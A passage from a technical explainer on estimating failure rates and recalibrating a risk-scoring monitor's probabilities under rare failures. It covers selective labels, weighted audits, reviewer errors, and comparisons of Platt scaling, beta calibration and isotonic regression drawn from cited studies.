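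If the company has labels for all million sessions but cannot train on all of them, it can keep the 1,000 failures and a random 20,000 of the non-failures. This multiplies the odds of failure by about 50 instead of 999. The 0.5% escalation threshold then corresponds to a raw score of about 0.20, which the company should check on labelled sessions before relying on it.

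## Collecting outcome labels when only flagged cases are reviewed

Recalibrating or testing a monitor requires labelled sessions that represent everything it scores. But when reviewers look only at the sessions it flags, the company learns the outcome of nearly every high-scoring session and of almost no others.

Suppose that in one week reviewers check the 5,000 sessions with the highest scores and find 500 failures. They also audit 2,000 of the other 995,000 sessions, chosen at random, and find one failure. Each audited session stands for 995,000 / 2,000, or about 498, unflagged sessions, so the monitor missed an estimated 498 failures. Adding the 500 it caught gives about 998 failures in a million sessions, a base rate of about 0.1%, compared with 10% if estimated from the flagged sessions alone.

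The estimate of 498 missed failures is based on a single session, so it is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 2,800, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 15% to 98%.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other cases, including financial auditing and content moderation.

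Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. It is normal for the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find five cancers. Among the people with biopsies, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Weighting the biopsied people to represent all 500 changes the sensitivity to 57% and the specificity to 91%.

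The company's data have the same problem. The monitor flagged 500 of the 501 known failures, so its recall appears to be 99.8%. It also flagged 4,500 of the 6,499 known non-failures, so its specificity appears to be 31%. After weighting, its recall is about 50% and its specificity is 99.5%.

The weighted figures are right on average, but they depend heavily on how many missed cases are found. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. In the company's audit, finding no failures would have made the estimated recall 100%, and finding two would have made it 33%.

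Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which the test had a true AUROC of 0.75. When 10% of people had their disease status checked, mostly those with high test results, 95% of the corrected AUROCs fell between 0.58 and 0.86. Checking more people did not help if almost nobody with a low result was checked. With 60% checked in this way, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 93% when 10% were checked and the checks were spread more evenly.

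### Why refitting on reviewed sessions recreates the distortion

Reviewing only flagged sessions acts like undersampling. It keeps about half of the failures but only 0.45% of the non-failures, which multiplies the overall odds of failure by about 111. A base rate of 0.1% becomes 10% among the reviewed sessions.

If an engineer uses 10% as the base rate in the prior-shift correction, the formula divides the odds of each raw score by 9 instead of 999. A raw score of 0.5 then becomes a risk of 10%, when the real risk is 0.1%.

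Fitting a recalibration map to the flagged sessions avoids that mistake, but the map has no data below the cut-off. It can therefore be accurate for flagged sessions and wrong for the rest. Suppose the lowest-scoring flagged sessions fail 3% of the time and the map assigns that rate to every lower score, as isotonic regression typically does. It would then predict 29,850 failures among the unflagged sessions, when only about 500 of them fail. It would also put every session above the 0.5% escalation threshold.

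Retraining the monitor on reviewed sessions has a similar weakness. All the non-failures in that dataset are false alarms, the hard negatives described earlier. The new model can learn to distinguish failures from false alarms, but its training data contains no ordinary sessions.

The damage can be worse when people choose which sessions to review using information that the model lacks. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. The models predicted which of these patients would have a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the same scores predicted major cardiac events over the next 30 days with AUROCs of 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

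Their explanation is that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually has the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, so tested patients with normal ECGs are unusually likely to be ill. A model trained on tested patients can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of illness. The two groups also had different outcome measures, which could explain a weaker result but not easily a reversed one. Models trained on conditions that show on an ECG still had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't, had an AUROC of 0.31.

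Customer complaints could mislead the company in the same way. For sessions with similar scores,

odds of failure among reviewed sessions = real odds × (chance of reviewing a failure / chance of reviewing a non-failure).

Suppose that one in 2,000 low-scoring sessions is a failure. Customers complain after half of those failures and after one in 1,000 harmless sessions, and reviewers check every complaint. The ratio in brackets is 500, so 20% of the low-scoring sessions they review are failures, compared with 10% of the flagged ones. A model retrained on these reviews could predict a higher failure risk for low-scoring sessions than for flagged ones. The company should treat sessions with complaints as a separate group, review all of them, and draw its random audit from the rest.

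### Inverse-probability weights

The audit calculation gave every audited session the same weight, but the method also works when some sessions are more likely to be audited than others. Let πᵢ be the chance that the company selects session i for labelling, and let yᵢ be 1 if the session is a failure and 0 if not. The estimated number of failures is the sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the labelled sessions.

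A failure with a 1% chance of selection gets a weight of 100. It counts as 100 failures if the company selects it and as none otherwise, so it counts as one on average. Flagged sessions are always selected, so their weight is 1. The same weights can make the labelled sessions reflect the natural failure rate for recalibration and testing.

This argument fails for any session with no chance of selection. If the company never audits sessions that score below some level, failures among them contribute nothing to the estimate, however many there are. Sessions in every score band therefore need some chance of selection, even a small one.

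As with hard negatives, the company should record each session's selection probability when it draws the sample, and it should also record which selected sessions never received a label. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical screening in India, shows how to handle such losses. Of 781 women who attended a follow-up examination, 670 had biopsy results. The researchers grouped the women by their results on three screening tests and weighted the 670 to represent the 781 within each group. This was the first step in a procedure to represent the full cohort of 2,331.

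The scores that guide the selection do not have to be calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about audits that group a model's outputs by its stated confidence. The estimate is valid if outputs are selected at random within each group and weighted correctly, and a better score only makes it more precise.

### Spending a fixed audit budget

Measuring recall by random sampling is expensive when failures are rare. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of labels needed is about R(1 − R) / (w²ε), where R is the recall, w is the desired standard error and ε is the base rate. To measure a recall of 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the company would need 100,000 random labels, which would cost $5 million.

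Audit rates that rise with the score are more efficient. Suppose that 350 of 500 missed failures are among the 45,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions, 100 are among the next 150,000, and 50 are among the other 800,000. The company could divide its 2,000 audits between these bands in several ways:

| Design | Audits in high, middle and low bands | Failures found on average | Average estimate of missed failures | Standard error |
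|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 90, 302, 1,608 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Rate rises with the score | 600, 500, 900 | 5 | 500 | 320 |
| Rate rises very steeply | 1,900, 50, 50 | 15 | 500 | 1,050 |
| High band only | 2,000, 0, 0 | 16 | 350 | 90 |

The company would need nearly 5,000 audits at a uniform rate to match the second design. The second design also recovers more of its cost, because its $100,000 of audits catch about five failures worth $10,000 each.

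The third design finds 15 failures a week but gives the worst estimate. Each audit in its low band represents 16,000 sessions, so one failure there adds 16,000 to the estimate. In most weeks the audits find no failures in the lower two bands, so the estimate is too low. The last design's estimate looks precise but always leaves out 150 failures.

When failures are rare, setting audit rates proportional to the square root of the risk gives the most precise estimate of the total number of failures. A band with 100 times the risk should have about ten times the audit rate. The company can use the monitor's corrected scores as a first guess at the risks, since a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Marchant and Rubinstein label in batches and use the results of each batch to adjust the selection probabilities for the next.

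Pinterest uses a similar design to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that every item can be selected. Over a year of production, using the score made the share of violations in the labelled sample 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

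Their simulations also show that favoring high scores too strongly when sampling can make estimates less precise. With 10,000 labels and a base rate of about 0.5%, sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to 20% of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates remained unbiased and the interval widened by up to 63%.

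*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares sampling designs for estimating a classifier's error rate. On one company dataset, 0.44% of the classifier's decisions were wrong. With 500 labels, the mean squared error of random sampling was 2.6 times that of sampling separately within groups, 4.2 times that of score-based sampling, and 6.3 times that of a design combining the last two methods. With 2,500 labels, score-based sampling did about as well as the combination.

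On a breast cancer dataset where the score was less useful, score-based sampling did slightly worse than random sampling, and the combined design did better than both. A company that does not yet trust its scores can therefore start with a few score bands and audit rates that differ moderately between them.

### Choosing which labelled sessions to train on

A company that saves computing time by training on only some of its labelled sessions will usually take a case-control sample. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, show how such a sample can give misleading results when the model has the wrong form.

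In their invented example, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic regression that leaves out this interaction can fit only one overall effect. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because balancing gives more influence to people without a family history. Correcting the intercept does not change the estimate of 0.44.

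Inverse-probability weights remove the bias but make the estimates noisier. Fithian and Hastie instead use a pilot model, such as last week's monitor, to predict each session's risk p̃, and keep a labelled session with probability |y − p̃|. If the pilot predicts a 2% risk, they keep a failure with probability 98% and a non-failure with probability 2%. When the pilot is accurate, the kept sample has about equal numbers of failures and non-failures at each level of risk. The company then adds the pilot's log-odds for each session to the new model's log-odds to undo the sampling.

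If the model has the right form and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data, the variance of the estimates is exactly twice what the full dataset would give. Keeping about three times as many sessions reduces the increase from 100% to 20%. Fithian and Hastie compared the three methods in two simulations, counting the data used for the pilot as part of local case-control's sample. Lower numbers are better:

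| Method | Squared bias, wrong model | Variance, wrong model | Squared bias, right model | Variance, right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Weighted case-control | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Local case-control | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

Most outcomes in the second simulation were easy to predict by design, which favours local case-control sampling. The method also needs the outcome of every session to select which sessions to keep, so it reduces computing time but not the number of labels required. If the labels came from an audit, the company still has to apply the audit weights when it trains the model.

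### Errors in the labels

Reviewers make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a tiny rate of false positives can distort the base rate. Let θ be the real base rate, r the share of failures that reviewers label correctly, and f the share of non-failures that they mistake for failures. The apparent base rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose that reviewers recognise every failure but wrongly label 0.1% of harmless sessions as failures. In a random sample with a real base rate of 0.1%, the apparent rate is 0.1% + 0.0999%, or about 0.2%, and about half of the apparent failures are harmless sessions. If reviewers also miss 10% of real failures, the apparent rate is still about 0.19%.

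Reviewers' false positives matter much more in the audit than among flagged sessions. If reviewers mislabeled 0.1% of harmless sessions as failures, they would mislabel about five of the 4,500 harmless flagged sessions, which hardly changes the total of 500. They would also mislabel about two of the 2,000 audited sessions. Because each audited session has a weight of 498, those two mistakes would add almost 1,000 failures to the estimate.

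If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the real base rate:

θ = (apparent rate − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it requires a very precise estimate of f. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the company would have to check about 25,000 labels on harmless sessions. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates on a random part of the same weighted sample, because a convenient set of test cases may be easier or harder to label than the real ones.

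A safeguard that takes less work is to have a second, more expert reviewer check every failure found in the audit. There will be only a few, and each has a large effect on the estimate. When its figures change unexpectedly, Pinterest similarly sends experts the violations that most affect the estimate.

Cheap automated labels make false positives more important. Pinterest's language-model labeller costs about 95% less per label than human review. At a similar saving, a $100,000 budget that covers 2,000 human audits would cover 40,000 automated ones. A random audit of that size would include about 20 real failures, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly label about 40 other cases as failures.

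### Reviewers who rarely see a failure

People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous. They reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. Taking majority votes raised the miss rate, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely when each voter is usually wrong.

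They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. Two thirds of the images were ones the platform wanted labelled, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers, and people received feedback on them. The researchers randomly divided the users into four groups, varying whether cancerous cells made up 20% or 50% of the feedback images, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

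When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the others. When 50% did, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the images they had to label were the same.

The researchers also tested whether recalibration improved people's probability estimates. They adjusted each person's log-odds with a fitted slope and intercept, averaged nine people's answers for each image, and adjusted the averages in the same way. In the group with 20% feedback, the final labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Labels made by combining nine yes/no answers missed 28%. Adjusting only the individual answers made the results worse, with people missing about 60%.

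As with rebalancing, lowering the researchers' 50% cut-off could have reduced misses by the same amount, because the final adjustment did not change the order of the images. But the adjustment also brought the probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies, which a new cut-off would not do.

Failures in the company's audit are far rarer than 20%, so its reviewers may miss an even larger share. If they miss half, the one failure they found represents about 1,000 missed failures instead of 500. Mixing audited and flagged sessions in one queue, with the scores hidden, would raise the share of failures among the sessions reviewers see from about 0.05% to 7%. The company could also add sessions with known outcomes and give reviewers feedback on them, as long as it excludes those sessions from its estimates.

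Balanced feedback increases false alarms, which makes it riskier for the company than for the labelling platform. A false-alarm rate of 3% is tolerable when 20% of images are positive, but at a base rate of 0.1% it would produce about 30 false failures for every real one. If the company uses feedback to make reviewers more alert, the second check on every apparent failure becomes even more important.

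## Recalibrating on data at the natural failure rate

The prior-shift formula removes only the distortion that the developers introduced by resampling or reweighting. The monitor may also be overconfident, or its class weights may have lost some of their effect during training, and neither problem appears in the training log. Recalibration can correct these errors too, but the number of failures in the labelled sample limits how complex the fitted map can be.

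### The calibration sample

The company must keep the calibration sample out of training. A flexible monitor can memorise its training sessions and give nearly all the failures among them scores close to 1. A map fitted to those scores would convert a high score to a failure probability near 1, which is wrong for new sessions.

When there are few failures, holding some out for calibration leaves even fewer for training. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, divided their training data into three parts, trained a model on two and fitted the calibration map on the third. They did this three times, using each part once for calibration, and averaged the three recalibrated models. Each failure therefore helps to train two models and recalibrate the third.

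The sample must also have the natural failure rate. Suppose the company holds out 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures. Its monitor was trained on balanced data, so about nine in ten of the held-out sessions that score 0.90 are failures. The fitted map therefore leaves the score at 0.90, although the real risk is 0.9%. A calibration plot on the same sample would not show the error.

An engineer can easily calibrate on rebalanced data by mistake if they rebalance the whole dataset before splitting it, then pass it to a library routine that sets aside its own calibration data. If the labels come from an audit, the calibration fit should use the audit's sampling weights.

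### Methods that fit one to three numbers

In this table, s is the raw score and x is its log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)]. Each method produces new log-odds, which the company converts back to a probability.

| Method | New log-odds of failure | Numbers fitted | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | x + c | 1 | The odds are wrong by the same factor everywhere |
| Platt scaling on the raw score | as + c | 2 | The real log-odds rise in a straight line with the raw score |
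| Logistic recalibration | ax + c | 2 | The real log-odds rise in a straight line with the raw log-odds |
| Beta calibration | a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c | 3 | As above, but the slope can differ between low and high scores |
| Smooth additive model | f(x), a smooth curve | Depends on the data | The risk changes smoothly with the score |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase | Depends on the data | The risk never falls as the score rises |

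To fit an intercept shift, the company adds a trial value of c to every session's log-odds, converts the results to probabilities and sums them. It then adjusts c until the total equals the number of failures in the sample. For a monitor distorted only by balancing, c is about −6.91.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the raw score alone. John Platt devised it for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number. Kull and colleagues show that its logistic form is exactly right if the scores of failures and non-failures follow normal distributions with the same variance. It can also be right for other distributions, because only the ratio of the two densities matters.

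Logistic recalibration runs the same regression on the log-odds. Here a is the calibration slope, so the method can correct predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Some models give scores of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds, so the company must first move those scores slightly away from 0 or 1.

Beta calibration is a logistic regression with two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s), whose coefficients are a and b. Near a raw score of 0, almost all the variation comes from the first input, and near 1 it comes from the second, so a and b act as separate slopes for low and high scores. When a = b, the method is the same as logistic recalibration. If the fit produces a negative a or b, the map may rank some sessions in the wrong order, and Kull and colleagues advise dropping that input and refitting.

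In tests on 41 public datasets with seven kinds of model, neither isotonic regression nor ordinary Platt scaling was significantly better than beta calibration for any model. Beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling for four of the seven, including logistic regression and a neural network. These results are weak evidence about rare failures, because the largest class was treated as the positive one in each dataset with more than two classes. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that beta calibration can correct only certain shapes of distortion, and that a badly distorted model may need a more flexible method.

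The name "Platt scaling" can refer to a version fitted on the log-odds or one fitted on the raw score. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) uses it for the log-odds version. The "sigmoid" option in the Python library scikit-learn, described as Platt's method, uses a model's decision function if it has one and its predicted probability otherwise. It therefore fits the log-odds version for logistic regression, whose decision function is the log-odds, and the raw-score version for a random forest, which has only a probability.

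### Staircases and smooth curves

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the cases by score and starts with each case in its own block. Whenever a block has a higher share of failures than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until no such pair remains. Each case's new probability is its block's share of failures.

Suppose eight cases, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 is a failure. The third case merges with the two non-failures after it, and the sixth merges with the seventh. The new probabilities are 0 for the first two cases, 1/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two, and 1 for the last.

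A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the straight line of logistic recalibration with a smooth curve. Fitting penalises bends, so the curve stays close to a straight line unless bending it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Why ordinary Platt scaling fails after undersampling

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, asked whether Platt scaling can undo the distortion from undersampling. It was already a popular choice for the job. They began with a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. If b is the share of non-failures kept, the odds formula gives

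ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln b + ln[s/(1 − s)].

Ordinary Platt scaling requires the left side to equal a·s + c, a straight line in s. But ln[s/(1 − s)] is curved and rises without limit as s approaches 1, so no a and c can match it. Logistic recalibration matches the left side exactly when a = 1 and c = ln b.

The running example shows how large the error can be. The line 5.49s − 9.65 gives the right log-odds at raw scores of 0.5 and 0.9:

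| Raw score | Real risk | Risk from this Platt map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 1.5% |

The highest raw score is 1, so this map never gives a risk above 1.5%. A line fitted to real data would differ, but it would also have a ceiling. With the four responses described earlier, the company would respond to the session with a 91% risk by reviewing it afterwards instead of shutting it down.

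Phelps and colleagues also proved that ordinary Platt scaling is right for one kind of flawed model. Suppose that the correct probability on the balanced data is 1 / (1 + exp[−k(s − m)]) for some constants k and m. The real log-odds are then

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln b − km + ks,

which is a straight line in s. With k = 10 and m = 0.5, such a model pulls its scores towards the middle, giving 0.72 where the correct balanced probability is 0.90. Platt scaling corrects this timidity and the undersampling in one step. They therefore advise using it after undersampling only if it would have suited the same model trained on all the data.

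The type of model does not reliably show how its scores are distorted, and a plot of failure rates against raw scores on held-out data is better evidence. Phelps and colleagues expect boosted trees and random forests to pull scores towards the middle. But Kull and colleagues found that one version of AdaBoost, an early boosting method, did this while another pushed scores towards 0 and 1, and Liu describes gradient boosting as overconfident. Findings on neural networks also differ. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found them well calibrated, while the network in Kull and colleagues' example pushed scores to the extremes.

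### Simulations with known risks

Phelps and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew each case's true probability of failure. In the rarest setting, this probability averaged 0.22%, and they kept 0.23% of the non-failures to make the training data roughly balanced. They made up four models. The first was perfect on the balanced data, the second pulled scores towards 0.5, the third pushed them towards 0 and 1, and the fourth was nearly right on average but had random errors in its log-odds.

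They fitted each map to 1,000,000 cases, which would contain about 2,200 failures, and tested it on another million. These are the root mean squared errors between the predicted and real probabilities, in units of 0.0001:

| Method | Perfect model | Timid model | Overconfident model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds formula | 0 | 14.41 | 88.13 | 6.20 |
| Ordinary Platt | 3.91 | 0.57 | 8.60 | 6.84 |
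| Logistic recalibration | 0.57 | 1.24 | 3.91 | 5.79 |
| Smooth curve on the raw score | 3.68 | 0.58 | 4.75 | 6.57 |
| Smooth curve on the log-odds | 0.58 | 1.69 | 3.68 | 5.79 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 6.89 |

The average risk is 22 in these units, so the formula's error on the overconfident model is four times as large. Isotonic regression has the same error for the first three models because it uses only the order of the scores, which is the same in all three.

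The formula alone would not correct the overconfident model's scores. If the company's monitor were equally overconfident, it would give a session with a real risk of 0.9% a raw score of 0.982, which the formula would convert to 5.2%. At the 0.5% threshold, the company would start reviewing sessions with a real risk of only about 0.2%.

These differences barely change the usual accuracy measures. With the perfect model, every method had a Brier score of 0.00213, almost all of it due to chance, because nobody can predict exactly which cases will fail. The error in the probabilities adds only its square, which is 0.00000017 for isotonic regression. Even the formula's error of 88 raised the Brier score only to 0.00221.

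Log loss distinguishes the methods better, and Phelps and colleagues recommend it for choosing between them. But on the million test cases, the total log loss was slightly lower for logistic recalibration (14,628) than for the formula (14,629), even though the formula's probabilities were exactly right.

The worst errors were on the riskiest cases. With the perfect model, both methods that used the raw score instead of the log-odds severely underestimated the highest risks. The problem is hard to see in averages because it affects few cases, but these are the cases a monitor is meant to catch.

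Ordinary Platt scaling can also lead a team to choose a worse model. A team that applied it to all four simulated models and compared the results would pick the timid model over the perfect one.

A test on real data gave a similar ranking. Phelps and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise one group of forest types, which made up 7.1% of 38,500 cases, after discarding 90% of the other cases. The log loss was 493 for logistic recalibration, 500 for the formula, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for ordinary Platt scaling. The calibration sample had only about 460 positive cases, and the test sample was the same size, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

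### Random forests and the total number of failures

A second study gives another reason to check the formula against data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in part of Alberta. Each case was one day in a 10-by-10-kilometre square, and fires occurred in 0.06% of the training cases. They trained random forests on undersampled data, applied the formula and added up the predicted probabilities.

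The predicted total number of fires should not depend on how many non-fires are kept for training or on how many input variables each tree split can choose from. It varied with both, and the largest predicted total was more than 40% above the smallest. Some random forests trained with only 0.1% of the non-fires predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred.

This is partly because the formula magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation that kept 3% of the non-failures, one forest's highest raw score was 0.984 and another's was 0.952. The formula turned these into risks of 65% and 37%. Individual decision trees also overpredicted by up to 23% on imbalanced data, an error the formula does not correct.

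An intercept shift would have removed the error in the total, because it forces the predicted number of failures to match the observed number in the calibration sample, but it would not have corrected the spread of the scores. Phelps and colleagues suggest beta calibration or a modified form of Platt scaling for these forests, but they did not test either.

### How few failures limit the choice

When most failures come from low-risk sessions, the standard error of a fitted intercept is about 1/√F on the log-odds scale, where F is the number of failures in a random calibration sample. Adding more non-failures hardly reduces it. The 95% interval for the odds is therefore a factor of about exp(1.96/√F) either way:

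| Failures in the sample | Uncertainty in the odds | Real risk of a session given 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Factor of 1.9 | 0.27% to 0.93% |
| 25 | Factor of 1.5 | 0.34% to 0.74% |
| 100 | Factor of 1.2 | 0.41% to 0.61% |
| 400 | Factor of 1.1 | 0.45% to 0.55% |

For the company's threshold, 25 failures may be enough. If the real risk at the threshold is 0.34%, the company wastes about $16 on each review there. If it is 0.74%, the company misses about $24 in savings on each session just below the threshold. A forecast of next week's failures would be much less useful if it could be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

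Fitting a slope as well as an intercept adds uncertainty at the extremes. Suppose the monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 and its log-odds are normally distributed with equal variance for failures and non-failures. With 25 failures, the 95% interval for a slope whose true value is 1 is about 0.78 to 1.22. The slope adds little error near a risk of 0.5%, where the typical failure lies. At a predicted risk of 9%, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.1 in the odds, so the true risk could be from 4.5% to 17%.

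These figures count failures in a random sample. Failures from a weighted audit count for less, and the effective number is roughly

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Under the audit described earlier, whose rate rises with the score, the company typically finds 500 failures a week among flagged sessions and about five in the audit. The five audited failures have such large weights that the effective number of failures across both groups is only about 10. The 500 flagged failures determine the upper end of the map precisely but give little information about risks below the cut-off.

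More flexible maps need more failures. Phelps and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 calibration cases, or about 220 failures. Here are the errors for the straight line and the smooth curve on the log-odds, in the same units as before:

| Model | Line, 220 failures | Curve, 220 failures | Line, 2,200 failures | Curve, 2,200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.77 | 4.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
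| Timid | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Overconfident | 4.48 | 4.49 | 3.91 | 3.68 |
| Noisy | 6.08 | 9.62 | 5.79 | 5.79 |

The curve was never better than the straight line with 220 failures, and with 2,200 it was slightly better, but only for the overconfident model. Phelps and colleagues still recommend the curve as the default when ordinary Platt scaling is not justified, because it did much better at higher base rates. At a base rate of 2.1%, about 2,100 failures were enough for the curve to cut the overconfident model's error from 31.1 to 12.3. The curve's performance therefore depends on more than the number of failures, and for failures as rare as the company's, the straight line is the safer method to start with.

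### Zeros and flat steps in isotonic regression

A shortage of failures affects isotonic regression most. Every step above zero must contain at least one failure, so a sample with 25 failures can produce at most 26 different probabilities, however many sessions it has. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that n cases can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different values.

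Every session that scores below the lowest-scoring failure gets a risk of exactly zero. Suppose the company fits the map to 25,000 random sessions with 25 failures, and 5,000 sessions score below all of the failures. Finding no failures in 5,000 sessions is consistent with a risk of up to about 0.06%. If the real risk were that high, the 200,000 such sessions in a week would include about 120 failures, and their predicted risk of zero could not justify a review no matter how serious a failure would be.

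Conversely, if the highest-scoring session in the sample happens to be a failure, the map assigns a risk of 100% to that score and every higher one. Flat steps also create ties, which the company has to break with the raw scores if it ranks sessions for review.

Rossellini and colleagues also proved that isotonic regression's average calibration error on new cases shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, whatever the data look like. No such guarantee is possible for ordinary Platt scaling. But their bound shrinks roughly as the inverse sixth root of the sample size, so cutting it tenfold takes about a million times as many cases. The bound is therefore not useful at a base rate of 0.1%.

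Isotonic regression on a small sample can make calibration worse. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, a 2026 paper, simulated a slightly flawed model with 1,000 cases. In about 95% of 1,000 repetitions, isotonic regression made the probabilities fit the test data worse. The scikit-learn documentation advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 calibration cases. But at the company's base rate, even 1,000 random sessions would contain only about one failure.

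Liu's results fit this pattern. Ordinary Platt scaling gave a lower calibration error than isotonic regression on four of the five datasets, and the exception was the dataset with the most positive cases. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which deals with insurance pricing, recommends isotonic regression for inspecting a model but says its steps are generally too crude for setting prices.

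### Choosing a method

The company should usually apply the formula before fitting a map. It subtracts ln k from each session's log-odds, where k is the factor from the training log, and then fits an intercept, or an intercept and a slope, to the result. For logistic recalibration, this gives the same predictions as fitting the raw log-odds directly, but the fitted values also measure what the formula missed. An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 mean that the formula missed little.

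Starting from the formula also helps when there are very few failures, because the company can combine it with the data instead of choosing between them. Suppose experience with earlier monitors suggests that the formula's odds are right to within a factor of 2, with 95% confidence. That experience carries about as much information as eight failures, so if the sample has F failures, the fitted intercept should get a weight of F / (F + 8). If the sample has 25 failures and the fitted odds are 1.5 times the formula's, the company would multiply the formula's odds by 1.36. With five failures, the fitted intercept's weight would be only 38%.

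The order matters more for the other methods. Beta calibration works better on the raw scores of a balanced monitor, because the formula moves almost every probability close to 0, where the data can hardly determine b. Ordinary Platt scaling also belongs on the raw scores, since it suits an underconfident model only when applied to them.

These cut-offs are rules of thumb based on the uncertainties above, and they refer to the effective number of failures:

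| Failures | After random resampling with a known k | If the size of the distortion is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Formula, adjusted partly towards the data | Rank sessions and collect more labels |
| 25 to 100 | Formula, then an intercept | Intercept only, with high risks treated as rough |
| 100 to 1,000 | Formula, then an intercept and slope | Logistic recalibration, or ordinary Platt if the model is clearly timid |
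| Over 1,000 | Compare the line, beta calibration and a smooth curve by log loss | The same comparison, with isotonic regression included if there are several thousand failures |

The right-hand column applies to SMOTE, boosted trees trained on duplicated failures and neural networks with heavy class weights. The company should not pull these fits towards the formula, which is unreliable for them. A team that compares several methods on the same test cases also needs fresh cases to measure the best method's performance, because its score on the original cases will be partly due to luck.

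If the developers kept extra hard negatives, the company should correct for the sampling rate of each kind of session before fitting the map, because a map that uses only the score makes the same adjustment for all sessions with the same score, whatever their kind.

With about 10 effective failures a week, the company would need two or three weeks of audits to fit an intercept and about ten weeks to fit a slope as well. Pooling ten weeks of labels works only if the monitor and the agents stay much the same over that time.

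## Adjusting when the failure rate in use is unknown or changing

A calibration map fitted to ten weeks of labels reflects the average failure rate over those weeks. If failures have since become rarer, its risk estimates are too high, even if the monitor ranks sessions as well as before.

### Prior shift

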